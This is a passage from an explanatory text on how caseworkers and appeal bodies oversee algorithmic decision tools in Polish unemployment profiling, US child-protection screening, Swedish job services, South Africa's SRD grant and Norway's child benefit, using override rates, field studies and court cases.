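The software used 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, including the person's age, sex and time out of work. A caseworker asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the answers from fixed lists. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The software turned the points into two scores, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work, and used them to assign the person one of three profiles. The shares below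 come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | Supposed chance of finding work | Share of unemployed people | Help they could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | A limited range, including money to start a business, plus profile II services in exceptional cases |
| II | Average | 65% | The widest range, including training |
| III | Lowest | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few offices ran |

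Moving someone from profile III to profile II could therefore give them access to most of what a job centre offered, if there was money for it. Unemployed people had no right to appeal their profile, so they depended heavily on the caseworker to notice a mistake.

Formally this was decision support, because the caseworker could accept the profile or change it. To change it, the caseworker had to type in a justification, and a message highlighted in green warned that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system" (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*).

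In its handbook, the ministry allowed caseworkers to change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match the answers. The ministry worried that people would cheat, and advised staff not to show them the questionnaire or the possible answers. Caseworkers could therefore override a profile because they doubted the claimant, not just the software, and some changes may have left people with less help.

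### How rare were the changes?

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 letter in which the labour ministry gave the heads of job centres the figure of 0.58%. AlgorithmWatch gives the share as "just under 1 in 100" and describes the statistics as early. The two sociologists later put the share of corrected profiles below 4%, which is consistent with 0.58% but also with a rate several times as high. Even at 4%, caseworkers would have left the software's result unchanged in 24 out of 25 cases.

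Nearly half of the caseworkers (49.3%) had made a change at least once, so many clearly knew how. In 2014 each caseworker had an average of 234 unemployed people. A caseworker who profiled that many people and changed 0.58% of the profiles would have made one or two changes in total.

Polish job centres accepted the results despite their objections to the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. (GISWatch gives the 44% as a share of staff.) Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, also describe staff who criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to overrule it. The screeners in Allegheny County behaved similarly, but they were only a few people in one office, whereas the Polish system covered a whole country.

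### Four influences on caseworkers

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people rely too much on software and neglected their working conditions. Using the Polish case, the article identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of factor that shape how frontline staff oversee a system. Other accounts of the Polish system give examples of each, though some examples could fit more than one category.

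In Poland, the ministry left the final decision to caseworkers, but it also wanted job centres across the country to apply the same standards, and it could see every change a caseworker made to a profile. A caseworker who often changed profiles might have looked like the kind of inconsistent official the reform was meant to restrain.

Workload was the clearest organisational factor. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. A four-minute interview left at most 15 seconds for each required question, so Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that caseworkers skipped some. Spending two minutes writing a justification would have lengthened such an interview by half. AlgorithmWatch also attributes the low override rate mainly to lack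 of time, along with fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. But nobody compared busy offices with quiet ones, so it is unclear how many more profiles caseworkers would have changed with more time.

Changing someone's profile could also create work later. In one office, caseworkers met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One caseworker there called it "a big plus" not to have to take care of the third group, since this left time for people who were easier to help. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses. This was a further reason to concentrate on people who were likely to find work anyway.

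Professionalism is harder to measure, but caseworkers clearly had different ideas of their job. Niklas found that many treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. An experienced caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she explained the questions in her own words because people found them confusing. A caseworker who only read them aloud could have got different answers from the same person, and therefore a different profile.

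Agreeing with the software was easier than overruling it, because caseworkers had to give a justification only when they made a change. The software also limited what they could record. Its list of 22 obstacles to finding work left out homelessness and a criminal record, both of which unemployed people often mentioned.

### Changes that leave no trace

Caseworkers could also use these gaps to influence the result. One said she would choose "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills for one whose main problem was personal hygiene. Another asked further questions until she found a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

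Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Suppose a man says he would travel three hours a day for a job, but only if it paid well. The caseworker has to decide whether that counts as being willing to commute. If she ticks the box, his points change and he may get a different profile, which she then accepts. The log shows she agreed with the software, and the man can't see what she ticked.

This is sometimes unavoidable, as when a caseworker has to fit homelessness into a list that omits it. But some caseworkers certainly steered the result, as caseworkers in Ontario did with their welfare software. The 0.58% therefore includes only the disagreements that remained after the caseworker had filled in the questionnaire, and nobody knows how many others caseworkers had avoided by the way they answered it.

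### Teams that decided before seeing the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The meetings took place soon after the county introduced a risk score on the same 1-to-20 scale as Allegheny's. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score and told those teams to discuss each report before looking at the score.

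One caseworker called a middling score of 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. Extreme scores got more attention, especially when they supported what the team had already decided. When a score didn't fit the team's decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool, arguing that it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it didn't account for a social worker already being involved. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the worrying events were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

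These objections may often have been right, since the tool did not use the new allegation. But in the transcripts, no caseworker questioned a score that matched the team's view. Caseworkers would not have challenged an error that matched their first impression, which is consistent with selective adherence.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after the team saw a high score. In one, a score of 16 made caseworkers reconsider an allegation of physical abuse in which the cause of the injuries was unclear. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues already assigned to the child's case. Overall, the study found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, although with so few reports it could have missed a moderate one.

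Teams changed their decision because of the software in two of 207 reports, or about 1%. The true share is higher because some teams could not see the score. The Polish figure is similar, but it measures how often people changed the software's decision. In both places, the first judgement usually stood.

The order may well have mattered, as it did in the experiment with alien patients, but the two settings also differed in other ways. The Colorado teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and could talk it over. Their software gave a score but no recommendation, so they didn't have to justify setting it aside. They also knew that researchers were recording them, which might have made them more careful. One team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score", so there was still some pressure to follow the software.

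### Interviews in which deference was rare

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three tools in Britain and the United States. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement and five ignored it, with some overlap between the groups. Only one deferred to it, and only in some circumstances. This practitioner first said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a hypothetical child with five flags, she said she would investigate immediately, even though her own contact with the child had raised no concerns. Snow thinks the practitioner may have been cautious rather than too trusting. No one described dropping a worrying case because the tool rated it low-risk.

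Snow's sorting of the answers makes deference look rarer. Snow counted practitioners as deferring only if they described relying entirely on the tool, but counted them as combining the tool with their own judgement if they were willing to reconsider a decision. Five of the 13 were talking about a tool they were not yet using. People may also not recognise their own deference. The Allegheny screener changed a recommendation after saying that the score never led to such changes.

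The interviews are more useful for understanding why people ignore a tool. Two practitioners used the same tool and knew its data were out of date. The first had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged, and learned there that the child had died. She felt the agency ignored her complaints, and she stopped paying attention to the tool. The second was invited to help improve the data and kept using the tool, with her own checks. A count of how often each of them disagreed with the tool would partly measure how the agency had treated their complaints.

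### What an override rate can show

Four imaginary offices each handle 1,000 cases, and in each one staff override the software ten times.

| Office | Errors the software would make if staff did nothing | What staff do | Override rate | Wrong results that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Correct all 10 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 200 | Correct 10 and accept the rest | 1% | 190 |
| C | 10 | Miss all 10 and change 10 correct results | 1% | 20 |
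| D | 200 | Prevent 190 by entering different answers, then correct the other 10 | 1% | 0 |

The offices perform differently, but a manager could not tell this from the override rate alone. Office A has excellent software and careful staff, while Office B lets 19 out of 20 errors through. Office C would do better if staff never changed the software's results. In Office D, staff do most of the work, but the log records it as the software's.

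The rate becomes more informative if the agency knows roughly how often the software is wrong:

**share of errors corrected by overrides ≤ override rate ÷ error rate**

If the Polish software had put 20% of people in the wrong profile, an override rate of 0.58% could have corrected at most 2.9% of those errors, and a rate of 4% at most 20%. These are upper limits because some overrides may be mistakes. If the software had been wrong in only 0.58% of cases, an override rate of 0.58% could have corrected every error.

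The Polish error rate is unknown, and it is unclear what would count as an error. The ministry wrote in an internal 2013 report that the split between the three profiles should be as close as possible to 20%, 60% and 20%. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and adjusted the formula to match. A person could therefore end up in a different profile without any change in their circumstances.

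*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis, and found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable. Such a tool is unlikely to have suited more than 99% of the people it sorted. The low override rate is therefore better evidence that caseworkers had reasons not to object than that the tool sorted people well.

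A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The software may be poor, staff may be rejecting good advice, or the rate may result from what researchers chose to count as a recommendation, as with the 36% departure rate at the child-protection hotline. Judging whether overrides improve decisions requires separate evidence about what happened to the people concerned.

To find the software errors that staff accept, an agency has to check cases that nobody changed. If it checked only overrides, Office B would seem faultless, because all ten of its overrides were correct. If a second caseworker decided 100 randomly chosen unchanged cases from Office B without seeing the software's results, she would probably disagree with about 19 of them. In Office A, she would probably disagree with none. In a system like Poland's, she would have to interview each person again, because the recorded answers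 already contain the first caseworker's interpretation.

Offices A and D would both pass this test. To tell them apart, the agency would also need to run the software on the second caseworker's answers and see how often the result changed. The agency would then know how much it depended on Office D's staff before deciding it could manage without them.

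## When caseworkers overrule the system, are the decisions better?

Overruling the system sometimes leads to better decisions. At the Allegheny County hotline, staff investigated many families whom a faulty score had rated too low, and a large share of them turned out to need help. In Sweden's employment service, caseworkers who overruled the software made the results slightly worse on average. Both findings were hard to establish because an agency's records rarely show whether an override was right.

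### The outcome nobody sees

It is hard to judge an override by its outcome, because no one sees what would have happened without it. Suppose software recommends that a jobseeker look for work alone, but a caseworker sends him on a course and he finds a job four months later. He might have found one in two months without the course. Likewise, if a supervisor decides not to investigate a family, the county may never learn what an investigator would have found.

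The outcome that would test the software exists only for the people an official selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Comparing averages doesn't solve it. Caseworkers send people on courses partly because those people seem unlikely to find work, so they may find fewer jobs than people who search alone, even if the courses help and the caseworkers chose well.

To get round this, researchers need cases where something other than the official's own judgement changed the decision. In Allegheny it was a software fault, in Sweden an appointment system, and in Colorado an experiment.

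### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool trained it on reports from 2010 to 2014, using records of each family's contact with child protection, welfare, the courts and mental health services. When it went live in August 2016, it predicted whether the county would place a child outside the home and whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score from either prediction for any child in the report. The threshold of 18 for a mandatory investigation applied only to the placement score, so staff could see a score of 19 with no "mandatory" flag.

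Some of the tool's scores were wrong because its queries to the county's databases sometimes returned a zero instead of the true figure, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the fault lasted until February 2019 and call screeners did not know about it. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Screeners could still open the databases and see the correct records.

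De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These rates would have been the same if staff had followed the display blindly. After investigating, the county accepted more than half of the families whose score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

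Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. In the same range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 66% of all families shown with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those who should not have had one.

The staff seem to have used the score while continuing to look at other information. A screener who never looked at the score could also have passed this test by relying on the phone call and the records, but the staff did not ignore the tool. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

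A more serious weakness is that the fault did not affect cases at random. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova could partly predict the size of the error from the details of the case. Families with too low a score may therefore have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. The paper used 23,626 reports and took account of the allegation, the screener and the month. Staff were still more likely to investigate when the score was too low, and the families they investigated were more likely to need services.

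The later paper also found weak evidence of deference. A false mandatory flag raised the odds of an investigation about two and a half times, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. But there were only 41 such reports, and neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found the same imbalance with different methods. Among similar reports with the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but under four points less likely if it was too high. Experienced screeners corrected for the fault no better than new ones. The study did not assess whether the decisions were good, because it had no reliable record of which children had been mistreated.

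Staff may have caught the low scores partly because they preferred to be cautious. Someone who investigates whenever there is doubt will correct many low scores without noticing that they are wrong. A false fraud flag in a benefit office is the opposite error, because the score is too high. The Allegheny evidence therefore gives Dana little reason to expect that staff will catch the error if the advances model wrongly flags her request.

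### The racial gap at the hotline

Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often reports led to an investigation when at least one of the children was Black. For the last row of the table, they calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of families but chosen those with the highest displayed scores.

| Who decides | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
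|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Staff kept the tool from widening the existing gap, but the gap did not shrink. They responded to scores in much the same way whatever the child's race, so the difference between the last two rows came from the other information they used. The calculation for the tool alone used faulty scores, so the tool might have done better with correct ones.

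The fault makes comparisons between families with the same displayed score misleading. At a given displayed score, staff investigated Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than white children. The gap disappeared once *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* accounted for the fault, because white children's displayed scores were more likely to be too high. An auditor who had only the displayed scores could have mistaken staff's correction of errors for prejudice. The decisions may still have been unfair, because the records behind the correct scores may reflect past discrimination.

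### Swedish caseworkers against the algorithm

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. In a remote meeting, the caseworker decided whether a jobseeker should look for work alone or join a programme, such as coaching or training. Jobseekers booked a time without knowing whom they would meet, so assignment was nearly random and each caseworker saw a similar mix of people. Private firms did the coaching and a separate unit monitored job searches, so caseworkers had few other ways to affect the results.

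The software used 26 facts about a jobseeker to predict whether the person would find work within six months. The agency said the software was right 68% of the time, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on statistics about the person's neighbourhood. Its training data were also poor. When the agency checked a sample of files, 20% to 25% mentioned a job or a course of study that nobody had entered in the register. The agency updated the software in April 2023 because it performed badly.

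Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance, a coaching programme, if the software had recommended something else. They could make other changes themselves, but the agency strongly advised them not to withhold coaching that the software had recommended. They overruled the software on whether someone should join a programme or search alone in about 13.5% of cases.

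Rambjer first asked how well caseworkers directed help to the people who needed it. A caseworker who does this well saves programme places for people who would struggle without them, so the people left to search alone should find work at a high rate. To compare a caseworker with the software, Rambjer held constant the share of people left to search alone.

Caseworkers sent some people into programmes whom the software would have left to search for work alone, so nobody knows how those people would have managed on their own. Rambjer estimated this from the differences between caseworkers. In an invented example, caseworkers who left 80% of people above a certain score to search alone saw 60% of those people find work. For caseworkers who left 90% alone, the figure was 58%. If the trend continues in a straight line, the figure falls to 56% when everyone searches alone, which is the estimate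 for the software. The method works only if the trend does continue in that way.

On this measure, the caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the software, and only 20% of them beat it. They appear to have been about half a point better than random assignment. (The text of the paper puts them half a point worse, but its table and its other estimates imply that they were better.)

The agency's managers had also weakened the software with a rule that made it easier for people to get a programme after a long time out of work. This moved places away from newly unemployed people with poor prospects. Without the rule, the software would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points instead of 1.8, so the rule reduced its advantage by almost as much as the caseworkers did.

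Need was not the agency's only aim, since it also wanted programmes to get more people into work. Rambjer's model gives the value of a programme place as:

**a × (1 − y) + (1 − a) × g**

Here y is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, g is how much the programme would raise that chance, and a is the weight the agency puts on need. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance without the programme and would gain 2 points from it, while another has a 50% chance and would gain 15. If the agency weighs need and benefit equally, the value of giving the place to the first person is 0.41, against 0.325 for the second. If it puts only a tenth of the weight on need, the values are about 0.10 and 0.19, so the second person should get the place. The software ranks people only by y, so it would choose the first in both cases. A caseworker who overrules it could therefore be right even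 if the prediction is perfect.

The employment figures do not suggest that caseworkers often made better decisions when they overruled the software. Overruling it at the average rate, rather than never, lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. Programmes can keep people from job-hunting at first, so six months may be too soon to judge, and after a year the difference was no longer clear. But most of the early loss came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes, not from how many they sent.

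Some kinds of override looked much better than others. When the system recommended job search assistance and caseworkers let someone search alone instead, they had to record a reason. People recorded as already working or about to start a job were 24 points more likely to find full-time work than the average jobseeker would have been. When the caseworker simply thought the person had good prospects, the difference was 7 points. People who had turned the programme down were 32 points less likely to find work. Letting them refuse may have respected their wishes, but it left many who seem to have needed help without it.

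The software also recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers almost closed the gap, assigning 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. But natives' employment fell as caseworkers overruled the software more, while immigrants' employment showed no clear change. Rambjer counts this as an improvement in fairness with a drawback. That judgement makes sense if a programme place is valuable in itself, but the natives who gained places may have been better off without them, at least at first.

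The agency's data did not record each decision directly. Rambjer mostly inferred it from whether the person started a programme within three months, so some apparent overrides may have been changes of plan after the meeting.

### The Colorado experiment

The Swedish study compares people using software with the software alone, whereas Grimon and Mills compared child-protection teams that could see a risk score with teams that could not. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its score available or hidden, and families reported again stayed in the same group. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate.

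The researchers measured harm from statewide hospital records, so the results did not depend on the agency's own opinion of its work. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, a small but statistically significant difference. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care differed from other children by 0.46 standard deviations.

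The 21% fall in injury admissions, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, is less certain. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned to make that comparison.

Seeing the score changed which families teams investigated, but it did not lead them to investigate more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom teams that had seen the score decided not to investigate also seemed to suffer less harm later, although that evidence is weaker.

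The score improved decisions without making teams favour high scores, perhaps because it saved them some research into the family's past. It summarised the family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family, which fits this explanation. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

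Grimon and Mills conclude that people and software together did better than either would have done alone. The trial provides stronger evidence for the comparison with people alone than for the comparison with software alone. The law did not allow the software to decide by itself, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, people and software together did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

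They also considered whether the county should have required teams to investigate the children with the highest scores, as Allegheny's mandatory flag was meant to do. When teams worked without the score, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only 0.1 when teams had the score. Teams with the score had apparently already found most of the children in danger, so a mandatory rule would have added many investigations for little benefit.

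The evidence on race is promising but limited. When teams couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children; when they could, the rates were similar. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

### Why the results differ

Staff in both child-protection offices had important information that the software's score did not reflect, such as a caller's description of a bruise or a drunken parent that morning. Swedish caseworkers also learned useful facts, such as that someone had a job starting the next month. But much of what caseworkers observe in a meeting, such as how keen a person seems, may be less useful for judging that person's prospects than it appears.

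Whether overruling the software improves decisions also depends on the purpose of the decision. The Colorado software predicted which children the county would remove from home, while the teams had to decide where an investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. The Swedish software also predicted only part of what the agency wanted to know, but caseworkers there had to guess how much a programme would help each person, and judging by the employment figures, they seem to have guessed badly.

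Errors were also easier to see in Allegheny than in Sweden. A screener in Allegheny could find a long history of reports in the database and notice that a score of 6 made no sense. A Swedish caseworker saw a recommendation without a score, and could hardly tell that the software had put too much weight on the jobseeker's postcode. The caseworker was unlikely to find out later, because jobseekers could meet someone different each time.

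Three studies cannot show which of these differences matters most, because the settings also differed in other ways. For example, the Colorado teams made decisions together, while Swedish caseworkers met jobseekers alone.

### When an override is worth making

For a yes-or-no decision, overruling a correct recommendation creates an error and overruling a wrong one removes an error. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. More generally, they help when:

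**q > 1 ÷ (1 + c)**

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how often they correct an error and how much worse the errors they correct are than the errors they create. If the software is wrong in one case in five, a caseworker who overrules it at random will create, on average, four errors for every one she corrects. That does more harm than good if the errors are equally serious, but the harm and benefit balance if missing a child in danger is four times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. This is one reason a cautious child-protection hotline can reasonably overrule low risk scores more readily than an employment office should overrule its software.

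An agency can't improve oversight just by asking for more overrides. Swedish caseworkers changed the recommendation more than 20 times as often as Polish caseworkers changed a profile, and on average their changes made decisions worse. The caseworkers who made better decisions than the software overruled it less often than their colleagues, although they were no more experienced. But banning overrides would also have been a mistake, because the agency would have sent people who already had a job to start to job-search coaching.

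## What can appeals tell supervisors, and what do they miss?

Supervisors can learn from appeals that a system is making a particular mistake, but not how often. They also learn little about people who don't appeal, some of whom don't know that anything has gone wrong.

An appeal can correct one decision, and it can also alert the agency to a fault in the system. Suppose Dana hears about the rent exemption from a friend, appeals and wins. She gets her money, but the online form still doesn't ask other claimants under 35 about exemptions, so the software keeps underpaying those who qualify for one.

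The second use requires whoever decides the appeal to record why the original decision was wrong. "Appeal allowed" alone could mean that Dana sent in a missing document, that a caseworker mistyped her age, or that the form left out a question. Somebody then has to group similar cases, because fifty claimants with Dana's problem might appeal to fifty different officials, each of whom would see only one case.

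The pattern also has to reach someone with the authority to change the form and search for claimants with the same problem who haven't appealed. An agency can fail at this step even when the message is clear, as when Australian officials kept the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme running after tribunal members had ruled against its method.

One appeal can be enough to expose a fault in software that follows fixed rules, because the same mistake affects everyone in the same position, as it did with the Dutch students' travel expenses. But when an appeal reveals an outdated entry in a database, someone has to check more entries to find out whether the problem is common.

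### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the system's accuracy. In every row of the invented example below, an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them (10%) wrongly, and appeals officials never overturn a correct refusal.

| How appeals work | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrong refusals that remain |
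|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form, and officials accept new evidence | 100 | 90 | 90 | 47% | 910 |
| One click, and officials accept new evidence | 500 | 4,500 | 450 | 9% | 550 |
| One click, but officials see only the original data | 500 | 4,500 | 50 | 1% | 950 |

In the first row, the long form deters most people from appealing, especially those who suspect that the refusal was right, so the success rate is nearly five times the error rate. In the second row, the success rate is close to the error rate only because half of each group appealed, which made the people who appealed typical of everyone the agency refused. In the third row, officials have only the data that led to the software's mistakes, and they miss nine errors in ten.

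The first and third arrangements leave almost the same number of people wrongly refused, but a manager who looked only at success rates would probably worry about the first and feel reassured by the third.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people. The South African Social Security Agency takes applications online and uses software to vet them. The software looks for the applicant in government databases, such as the tax and unemployment insurance records, and checks with banks whether the applicant received more than R624 that month.

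Both checks make mistakes. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (North Gauteng High Court, Pretoria, 2025), both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check counted every deposit as income. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives a temporary loan and money received on behalf of someone else as examples of deposits that are not income. May (2026) describes Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother who lost the grant because of the bank check in January 2023, after receiving it for almost two years.

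The regulations barred people from submitting any evidence on appeal that they had not given when they applied, and the online application let them upload only what it asked for. A woman whose brother had paid his children's school fees through her account could not have submitted a letter from him to explain the deposit at either stage.

The National Treasury nonetheless argued in its defence that appeals reduced the harm from wrongful refusals, and that a broader appeal could also settle cases where the bank and the databases disagreed. The government conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow.

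In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the ban on new evidence was unconstitutional and removed it by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. Twala also declared the database and bank checks invalid and said that people must be able to apply at the agency's offices. Twala thought a broader appeal would not have been enough, because applicants would have had to wait too long.

The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations that brought the case, told the judges that people lodged a million appeals a month and that 99% failed, and he called this "a massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The judges had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

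Few appeals succeed. In 2024 the Department of Social Development itself said it had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million, according to the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024). John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, attributed this to better data validation, which he told The Citizen had detected and excluded many applicants and appellants. Appealing online also takes little effort, so many people who don't qualify may try. The refusal rate alone therefore can't show that the system is broken.

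The way the tribunal checks appeals is more worrying. Herman van Eeden, representing the department, told the judges that the tribunal verifies the information it receives from the databases. This is close to the third row of the table. If only one appellant in ten had been wrongly refused, a tribunal that granted 1% of appeals would have corrected at most a tenth of those errors.

The true number of errors is uncertain. Brickhill cited sources that put wrongful exclusions as high as 33% of applicants. The court papers contain a similar estimate from 2021, that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people move in and out of work, so it is a good reason to be wary of old data but only a rough estimate of how many people lost the grant.

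Van Eeden also said that the agency tells unsuccessful applicants the reason, so they can correct their details in the relevant database. Twala had called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records. The agency also loses information this way. If an applicant persuades the tax authority to fix an entry and then gets the grant, the agency may count both the refusal and the approval as correct, and nobody learns that the refusal was wrong.

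### Appeals staff can defer too

Members of the South African tribunal come from outside the department and the agency, so they have less reason than a caseworker to protect the original decision. But their independence doesn't help much if they have only the database entries that led to the refusal. They can uphold the refusal because it matches those entries, without checking the entries against another source.

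A member who rereads the same data is also very unlikely to find an error, so even a conscientious one might stop looking closely, as the incentive model predicts. The workload would also discourage close checking, since a million appeals a month, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time staff. A member who has just upheld 99 refusals may expect the next appellant to be wrong too.

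A 99% refusal rate doesn't show whether tribunal members have stopped checking or are checking carefully against bad data. Extra time might help members who have stopped checking, but those working from bad data need evidence that the software never had, such as a bank statement or the appellant's explanation of a deposit.

### People who never appeal

Figures that lawyers gave the Supreme Court of Appeal suggest that most refused applicants don't appeal. Van Eeden said the online system reaches 15 million people a month, and Brickhill put the number of approved beneficiaries at 8.5 million. If the other 6.5 million were all refused, a million appeals would mean that about 15% of them appealed.

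Mokoele said that most appellants now realise appealing may not help. If more people come to believe this, fewer will appeal, and a supervisor who counts appeals could conclude that the system is making fewer mistakes.

Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, looked for some of the people whom appeals miss. They surveyed 900 adults living in poverty who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months, starting in December 2023. On average, 76% were eligible in any given month. The researchers deliberately looked for poor people without the grant, so this figure is not the system's error rate. They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the court case.

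Some of these people had no refusal to appeal because they had never applied. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), a quarter of respondents who had never received the grant had not applied for it, and about 70% of those were eligible. Some didn't think they qualified (23%), had no device to apply on (15%), or thought they qualified but expected a refusal (12%).

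The government has made the mistake of judging whether applicants can get online by the ones who complain there. The organisations that brought the case had cited complaints that applicants posted on X. *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (Press Portal, 2026) reports that the department called those posts "confirmation" that applicants have access to digital platforms, and so argued that online applications are no barrier. But people without phones can't post their complaints on X. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal judges also questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

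### Parents whom the Norwegian system doesn't find

Norway's child benefit avoids many of these problems because most parents don't have to apply. Since 1998, software has created a claim when a newborn enters the national resident register, and payments start the month after the birth. The welfare agency notifies the parent before it pays, so that the parent can report a mistake, and caseworkers routinely check new claims for irregularities (Larsson and Haldar, 2021, *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*).

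Both safeguards cover only claims that the software has created. A caseworker could check every claim correctly and still never come across a parent whom the software had left out. This is an omission error. Skitka's students could have caught theirs by looking at a gauge, but the caseworker has no equivalent to check.

The software leaves out many eligible parents, including foster parents, mothers not registered as living in Norway, parents of children born abroad, and families in which the father already receives the benefit for other children. These parents have to apply, often more than once, and wait longer for the money. In 2019, 36,583 people received the benefit automatically and 16,840 (31.5% of the total) received it after applying.

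That percentage is not an error rate either. The applicants did get the benefit, and the agency had deliberately excluded them from automatic payment because it could not confirm from the register that they qualified. Neither figure includes eligible parents who never applied. Some may reasonably assume that a benefit most people get automatically would have arrived if they were entitled to it.

The agency could automatically pay everyone the software identifies, but Larsson and Haldar point out that it would then pay more people by mistake. Supervisors would at least have a chance of finding those mistakes, because each payment would be in the records and the recipient could report it. When a parent gets nothing and doesn't apply, there is no payment to check and no recipient to report a mistake.

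The system also covers a smaller share of parents than it once did, mainly because more foreign workers have moved to Norway. The software could keep working as designed while coverage fell, and appeals would give little warning of the decline. A rising share of manual applications would be a better sign.

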